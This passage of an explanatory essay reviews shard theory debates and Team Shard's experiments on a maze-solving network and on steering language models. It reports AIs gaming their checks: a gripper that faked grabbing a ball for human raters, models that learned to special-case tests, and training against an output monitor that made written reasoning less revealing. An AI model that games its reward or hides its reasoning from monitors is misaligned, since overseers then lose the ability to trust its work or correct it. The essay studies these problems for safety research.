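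John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought most of the steps were basically right but that one assumption was fatal. He argued that human trainers make mistakes that follow patterns. If they sometimes reward a convincing fake, then "looks like a diamond to people" predicts reward better than "is a diamond", and training will favor an AI that pursues whatever the trainers approve. Pope answered that people do not infer that they have reward circuitry from the rewards they receive, and that networks often memorize exceptions without inferring the process that generated them. Wentworth replied that the AI only needs to learn a simple pattern in the errors, not understand the whole process. He cited an AI that human raters had trained to grab a ball, which learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball so that it seemed to be grabbing it.

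Turner and Pope expected such an AI to value both real diamonds and the fakes. Turner thought this acceptable, since the more values influence the AI's decisions, the more likely it is that the trainers' intended one is among them. Wentworth countered that shards that exploit the trainers' errors would keep gaining strength, and that a group of similar shards could then together control the AI's decisions. He also noted that the plan didn't reward making diamonds, so the AI might want only to be near them, and might even come to dislike distant ones. Turner thought an interest in making diamonds would probably develop anyway, but agreed that the trainers could add diamond-making to the tasks.

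The o3 results support Wentworth's concern about later training, because the grader influenced that model more as RL went on. They do not test Turner's claim, which is about values formed before an AI knows anything about its training, because pretrained language models do not meet that condition.

### Whether shards would merge into one utility function

The values handshake resembles an older argument about advanced AI, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes and rejects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The argument's first premise is that certain theorems prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about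 and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AIs will not follow dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that they will be representable as expected-utility maximizers. People who make the argument usually add that these AIs would seek power and resist changes to their goals.

Thornley objects that no theorem supports the first premise. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected-utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but it does not concern dominated strategies. One axiom, completeness, requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness.

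Completeness can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose that a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg (A) and her long-lost wedding album (B). If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg (A⁺) would decide the matter, but it may well not. A utility function u that treated each lack of preference as a tie would need

u(B) = u(A) and u(B) = u(A⁺),

which is impossible, because she prefers A⁺ to A and so u(A⁺) > u(A). This seems to leave her open to exploitation. She might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule she keeps the album. He showed that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it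 can reason backward from them.

An agent made of shards has a further problem, because its preferences shift with context. For example, an AI that stops to look at diamonds before collecting distant ones makes a dominated choice, meaning that another available option is better by its own values. To avoid this, it needs something that persists across contexts, such as a plan to collect the distant diamonds first, but it doesn't need a single utility function for every decision.

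Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that such an agent would still gain by moving closer to maximizing a single utility function. They imagined sharing a pizza that they swap for another only when both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most. Wentworth therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities, set so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They would then sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which both prefer. Further agreements can bring further gains until the pair behaves like a single utility maximizer. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that groups like this have no such incentive, but Soares persuaded him otherwise.

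Wentworth and Lorell did not present this as a rigorous proof. Their traders look ahead when making the agreement but not when trading, and the agreement may fail if the two expect different offers. Applying the argument to shards also assumes that shards can make agreements, the step Kokotajlo found missing from the theory.

Turner nonetheless expected many agents made of shards to end up maximizing expected utility. In his example, an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds daydreams about dogs at work and ends up with less of both, so both shards favor a way of deciding that avoids this waste. In a remark quoted in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, he described the resulting utility function as a "measuring stick". He thought the shards would reject any function whose results they could foresee and disliked. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* is more doubtful that shards would merge in this way,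 and asks why people, animals and large AI models do not already behave like maximizers if the pressure to do so is so general.

One reader asked Turner whether the merger would be safe. Simple shards might choose a bad function by mistake, or competition might force them to merge before they are ready. The merged function might also suit the AI's shards but not people. Turner's argument barely addresses this last worry, because a merger can only preserve the values that training has already produced.

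Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' preferences are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger models' choices between pairs of outcomes fit a utility function better, and that the largest models violate transitivity less than 1 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicates part of this with seven models. On average, a single ranking predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing. But the study also found that these preferences failed to work as incentives for the models' behavior.

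*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test of coherence. The researchers varied the statements that models compared and checked whether preferences moved consistently in one direction. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 percent of cases without reasoning and 59 percent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54 and 74 percent, so reasoning seems to matter more than size. This fits Turner's expectation that reflection makes an agent more coherent, though reasoning about an answer falls far short of reasoning about one's own values.

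*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divided models' errors into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This counts against assuming that a long-running AI will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. It is not direct evidence for shards, however, because shards should make behavior differ systematically between contexts, not randomly within one.

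### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Soares feared a more abrupt change, which he called the sharp left turn. He predicted that an AI's capabilities would at some point generalize widely while its alignment did not. The usual precedent is human evolution. Humans became far more capable in a short time, and they now use contraception even though evolution selected them for genetic fitness.

Pope disputed this comparison in two essays in 2023. The first, in March, raised many objections to what Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had said in an interview. Yudkowsky had cited people's love of ice cream, which did not exist when humans evolved, as an example of training that produces unintended desires. Pope answered that people come to love ice cream because eating it triggers reward. The lesson for developers would be to avoid rewarding an AI for things they do not want it to do.

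The second essay, Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), won a first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Pope attributed the jump in human capabilities to the difference in speed between evolution and learning. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. He wrote that in most species this learning is lost when the animal dies, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

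Pope argued that AI training has no such reserve of discarded learning, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. To repeat what happened in evolution, he said, they would have to build an inner learning process whose objective didn't mention human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He also denied that modern people show how a trained system's values change in a new environment, because a modern person is a new brain that has learned from different experiences, more like a separate training run.

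Pope still thought AI progress might speed up sharply if AIs contributed to AI research or sought out their own training data. But he expected a smaller jump than the human one, and thought developers could study both processes in existing systems. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and expected no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. All of those advances came from human researchers, so the list is weaker evidence about what would happen once AIs do most of the research.

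Pope concluded that people should stop using evolution to forecast AI progress. He compared it to a car company whose cars explode because the insane clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from that failure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called the conclusion "quite a leap" in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). He argued that by this standard people would have to give up most historical comparisons, since the causes of past events are often understood and rarely apply exactly to AI. A reply on Pope's side said the clowns were meant to show that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes.

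Kulveit thought Pope's account of evolutionary history was misleading because other animals also pass on learned behavior, so culture alone does not explain the sudden jump in human capabilities. Another commenter argued that AIs improving other AIs would closely resemble people teaching people, which Pope himself credits for the human jump. Pope's argument shows that the human case is weak evidence for a sudden jump during a single training run, but it is less convincing about a series of AIs that build on one another's work.

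Byrnes returned to the dispute in January 2025 with a review of the sharp left turn debate. He also thought human evolution was a poor analogy for AI development, but he thought the concern remained. He focused on autonomous learning, in which an AI develops new ideas and judges for itself whether they make sense, without human data. Such an AI could keep becoming more capable and end up in situations far from those in which people had shaped its values.

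### "AI is easy to control"

In late 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, launched the AI Optimism project with the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. One of their main arguments was that developers can adjust every part of a network directly, whereas parents and governments can only influence people from outside. They thought gradient descent would therefore tend to dismantle a network's secret plan against its developers and reuse the circuitry for something that improves performance.

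Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was much more pessimistic. He pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without acting on it, and the brain's learning does not necessarily erase it. The argument therefore fails for human brains, and might fail for AIs that learn as brains do. Belrose replied that it should hold for almost any system that developers align by adjusting its internals directly, even if the system does not resemble a language model. But a hidden aim might still survive if it made an AI behave well throughout training, since the updates would then tend not to weaken it.

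In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares objected that having a network's weights is very different from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow. Pope answered that Soares had misread the argument, which was about how well developers can optimize a network, not whether they understand it. The clarification is fair, but it makes the argument depend more on the training signal. Developers who cannot tell which values a network has learned can still adjust it precisely toward higher scores, but Wentworth's fake diamonds would also earn high scores.

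### Tools and agents

In 2022, Turner already thought advanced AI was more likely to come from language modeling than from RL, but he wrote the diamond AI story around RL because he was more comfortable reasoning about it. He later expected the most important AIs to be language models that people use as tools, rather than agents like the diamond AI. If so, much of an AI's direction would come from its users, so what a single policy network would want after long reflection would be a less urgent question.

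Since then, developers have used RL to train language models that reason at length and act as agents. People still use them as tools, but their training follows much the same order as the diamond proposal, with prediction first, then imitation, then rewards on increasingly difficult tasks. The main difference is that no single object, like the diamond, appears in all of these tasks. Turner expected the diamond shard to grow strongest because diamonds would be present at every reward and the AI would be thinking about them. In the training of current agents, a grader's approval accompanies reward more consistently than anything else does, so the same reasoning gives some grounds to expect models to care about graders.

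These agents are also relevant to Pope's argument about evolution. One commenter asked whether long chains of reasoning had brought back two levels of learning, since a model can now work out much more between weight updates. The resemblance to evolution is limited, because training scores each attempt and the model's objective can refer to what people want. The resemblance would be closer if agents kept what they learned from one task to the next and passed it to their successors, as people do through culture.

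## Experiments on a maze-solving network and on language models

Turner found collaborators through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer joined his shard theory stream in the program's third round, in early 2023, and two independent researchers, Monte MacDiarmid and David Udell, worked with them. The group, which called itself Team Shard, wanted to look inside a trained agent for several goals, each activated by different situations, and to see whether the agent's past rewards predicted which situations activated which goal.

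### The mouse and the cheese

The team took its agent from a study of goal misgeneralization by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. The agent, a network of 3.5 million parameters, moves a mouse through a maze. It takes an image of the whole maze as input, has no memory, and at each step moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO on 100,000 random mazes. The mouse started in the bottom-left corner and earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese almost every time.

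When the cheese is not in the top-right corner, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what they called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4 percent accurate. A statistical model was 82.4 percent accurate using only three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

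A simple reward-seeking agent should ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese. It would discount the cheese only for the number of steps needed to reach it, which depends on the walls. Turner had predicted from shard theory that how near the cheese looked in the picture would also matter, because in training the mouse had mostly earned its reward when the cheese was close by.

The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Turner, Mini and colleagues published the first results in a March 2023 post with the same title as the paper, and reported the effect prominently. A reader warned that the distances were strongly correlated, which can make regression estimates misleading. When the team reran the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not improve the predictions in some of the regressions. The cheese's distance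 from the corner was a more consistent predictor. The mouse would make a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but not a two-square detour for cheese farther from it.

### The cheese vector

Turner's first idea for changing the mouse's behavior was simple subtraction. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times, and recorded the activations about halfway through the network. These are 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels of 16 by 16. The difference is the cheese vector:

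v = A(maze with cheese, start) − A(maze without cheese, start).

As the mouse then moved through the maze, they replaced the activations A at that layer with A − v. At the starting square, this exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese, but at other squares the terms don't cancel, so the result was not guaranteed.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent. Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. The team also built a vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, while subtracting it did little.

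Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from detecting anything at the cheese's location. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. It also implies that a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found this to be true. In many mazes, but not all, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as it would if there were no cheese.

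Grietzer then noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team found eleven such channels and tested them by overwriting their values with those from a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

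Setting a single number in channel 55 to 5.5 was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. This worked best for targets near its usual route to the top right. Mini and colleagues scored the edits by the average probability, per step, that the mouse would walk straight to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

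Shortly before publishing these results, Turner had asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) to forecast them. One question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places, in at least three quarters of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01 percent of the activations. Readers gave probabilities from 1 to 40 percent. The single-number edit worked better than most of them expected, but it probably fell short of the standard in the question. Turner roughly guessed that edits to eleven numbers succeeded half the time when the target was the top left and 14 percent of the time when it was the bottom right. One reader expected the pull of the cheese to stop abruptly about five squares away, but it faded gradually. Turner promised a retrospective on the forecasts, but later said the team did not have answers to all the questions.

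### Goals or heuristics?

Turner regarded the study as strong evidence for shard theory. He argued that it refutes a confident version of the view that training selects whichever goals earn the most reward. Going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward, since the cheese could be on any of 25 squares there, so such selection should have produced a mouse that always pursues the cheese. One commenter doubted that anybody held this view, because it would also imply that training always produces a network that memorizes its training data.

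Another commenter asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just hold the network's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that are not motivations, and that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as retargeting its pursuit of cheese. Grietzer added that the various cheese channels seemed to trigger the pursuit under slightly different conditions. The commenter agreed that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but expected that editing a much smarter agent's beliefs would not reliably control what it did. Turner accepted this and said he mainly wanted to understand how training shapes motivation.

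The commenter's reading of channel 55 fits the data at least as well as Turner's. Subtracting the cheese vector looks like hiding the cheese, and writing a number into channel 55 looks like showing the network cheese that isn't there. Neither edit isolates anything that could be called wanting cheese rather than seeing it. Still, the mouse can walk around walls to a place the researchers chose, so the network must have a navigation routine that accepts different targets, not just a fixed reflex.

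The results show that several influences compete for control of the mouse and that their strength depends on the situation, though "goal" may be too strong a word for them. Turner thought a network of this design was very unlikely to search through routes, so it can't show how shards would bid for plans or bargain. Kokotajlo and Ngo had found that part of the theory missing. The team also acknowledged that a more complex utility function might fit the behavior, such as one that rewards every moment spent near the corner and adds a bonus for cheese.

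The mixture of influences may also come from narrow training and disappear with more variety. One reader predicted that a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block would reach it more than 95 percent of the time in new mazes. Turner, who knew the original study's results, praised the prediction, though he had found a few runs in which even a mouse trained this way went elsewhere. If broader training makes one influence dominant in almost all situations, describing the network as having a single goal is nearly as accurate as describing several influences, and much shorter.

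### From mazes to language models

The March post ended with a conjecture that similar arithmetic might change a language model's values. Researchers could prompt a model to be nice and then not to be nice, take the difference in activations, and add this "niceness vector" whenever the model runs. Perhaps they could also subtract deception, though Turner and his colleagues thought this would probably not work.

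Turner had initially thought there was a 60 percent chance that such edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. He lowered this to 35 percent when several other vectors failed on the mouse, then raised it to 65 percent after further results. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that its researchers had altered internally so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Turner then claimed credit for foreseeing the importance of such methods. His claim was reasonable as far as the technique was concerned, but making a model talk about a bridge is very different from changing its values.

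In May 2023 the team applied the method to GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had released in 2019. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call it activation addition. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads the list and adds something to it. The researchers choose a prompt p₊ that has some property and a contrasting prompt p₋. They run the model on both, take the activations h entering layer l, and add the difference to the activations for the user's prompt p:

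h′ₗ(p) = hₗ(p) + c · [hₗ(p₊) − hₗ(p₋)].

The coefficient c sets the strength. The model's weights do not change, and the method needs no training beyond the two extra runs.

In their main example, p₊ is the word "weddings", p₋ is blank, l is 16 and c is 1. The researchers applied this vector while GPT-2-XL processed sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of which mentioned weddings. It made the model better at predicting the sentences about weddings and no worse at predicting the others. They also tried adding the vector at different layers and counted how often the model wrote about weddings on its own. At the best layer, the sixth, it did so more than 90 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent without steering. With a vector made from "Love" minus "Hate", the model continued the opening "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

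The gains were smaller on standard tests. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112 on prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, but it also made the model's writing less fluent. The newer LLaMA-3's score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency. To check whether the model kept its other abilities, Turner and colleagues had it complete factual sentences from a general-knowledge test. They reported that steering preserved this knowledge.

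These experiments have a looser connection to shard theory than the maze study does. GPT-2-XL learned only to predict text, so it has no history of rewards that could have built shards. The results support the idea that a network represents some topics and sentiments as directions that researchers can add and subtract, but they provide no evidence about how values form.

### Where steering vectors fail

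Later studies tested the method on many more behaviors and found it much less dependable than the early examples suggested. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined a common variant that averages over many pairs of examples. If dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, the steering vector is

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

Braun applied it to Llama 2, another Meta model, on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Earlier work had shown that such vectors help on average for many behaviors, but have no effect on some individual questions and shift the answer in the wrong direction on others.

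Braun found that a vector tends to work when the differences dᵢ point in similar directions, so that their average represents them well, and when examples with and without the behavior lie far apart along v. Different ways of wording the training prompts produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concluded that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents a behavior. The interpretability company Goodfire starts from the same limitation in *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* and looks for curved paths to steer along. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three steering methods other than activation addition on up to 36 models and found that their effects also varied substantially.

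At Google DeepMind, Turner and Kurzeja tried to make Gemini more truthful. They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, to train a steering vector directly. With the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions in the prompt as examples raised it by only 4. After Google updated the models, steering reached 92.6 percent on the new version, but example questions in the prompt reached 95 percent, and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute did at least as well. Turner and Kurzeja also found that an apparent improvement on a second test came from reversed answer labels. They described the result as largely negative and ended the project.

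The vector still worked on TruthfulQA. The older model had been poor at learning from examples in its prompt, which had made steering look better by comparison. A steering vector can still be useful for investigating what a model represents, but its practical value for controlling the model's behavior depends on whether it works better than a good prompt.

### Team Shard's later research

By 2024 the group had turned from editing trained networks to influencing how training organizes them. Alex Cloud, who joined as a trainee that summer and soon became Turner's co-mentor, led the work on gradient routing. Ordinarily, every training example can change every parameter in a network. With gradient routing, developers decide in advance which parts of the network each kind of example may change. In its simplest form, the update to parameter θᵢ from example x becomes

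θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ,

where L is the training loss, η is the step size and mᵢ(x) is 0 if the developers want to shield that parameter from that example.

The group used this to confine an unwanted ability to one region of a language model and then delete that region. They also trained a small reinforcement-learning agent with different behaviors in separate modules, even though they labeled only some of its experience. In shard theory's terms, this resembles choosing in advance where a shard will grow. But the method works whether or not the theory is true, because it relies only on gradients changing parameters.

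*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (August 2025) draws on the theory much more directly. Turner suspected that a model could learn to cheat even if training never rewarded cheating, and Ariana Azarbal ran the experiments. She gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with a set of tests that included a wrong one, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. In the system prompt, she urged the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28 percent of the time. Azarbal kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and ended up with 146. She then removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt and trained the model on these solutions.

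On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than it had before. When the training kept the original prompt, cheating decreased. The likely explanation lies in the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. Half of the honest samples mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. Training raises the probability of the whole text, which has two parts:

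log π(reasoning, answer | prompt) = log π(reasoning | prompt) + log π(answer | prompt, reasoning).

Azarbal selected samples by their answers, but training also strengthened the reasoning in those samples. Trained with a neutral prompt, the model learned to think about passing tests without being asked.

The same data also increased cheating in GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, but training with the original prompt reduced it more. This transfer between models makes it unlikely that the effect is purely "subliminal learning", a phenomenon Cloud had helped discover, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated data.

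Turner called the experiment a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. One commenter pointed out that it supports a narrower claim, since written reasoning is part of the model's output and training on it would unsurprisingly produce more of it. Turner's original claim was about the hidden computation behind an output, and the gradient might instead strengthen some easier way of producing the same words. Several readers asked for a version of the experiment that trained on the answers alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. Others objected that researchers had worried about good behavior for bad reasons long before 2022. Azarbal and her colleagues thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheat, since it depends on changing the prompt between generating the data and training on it.

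Later work from the group found that training a model against a monitor that sees only its final output can also make its written reasoning less revealing. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to precede innocent-looking output, so rewarding the output reinforces both. This again fits Turner's account of reinforcement, though the effect could occur even if values weren't made up of shards.

Team Shard still exists, but its research is no longer mainly about shard theory. On MATS's *Team Shard* page, Turner and Cloud invited applications for the summer 2026 round. By then Turner was working independently and Cloud was at Anthropic. According to the page, Turner is now trying to train invariants into models' behavior, and the two mentors will support any conceptually motivated experimental research that makes advanced AI safer. Cloud has also worked with another group to extend gradient routing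 to dangerous knowledge in large models.
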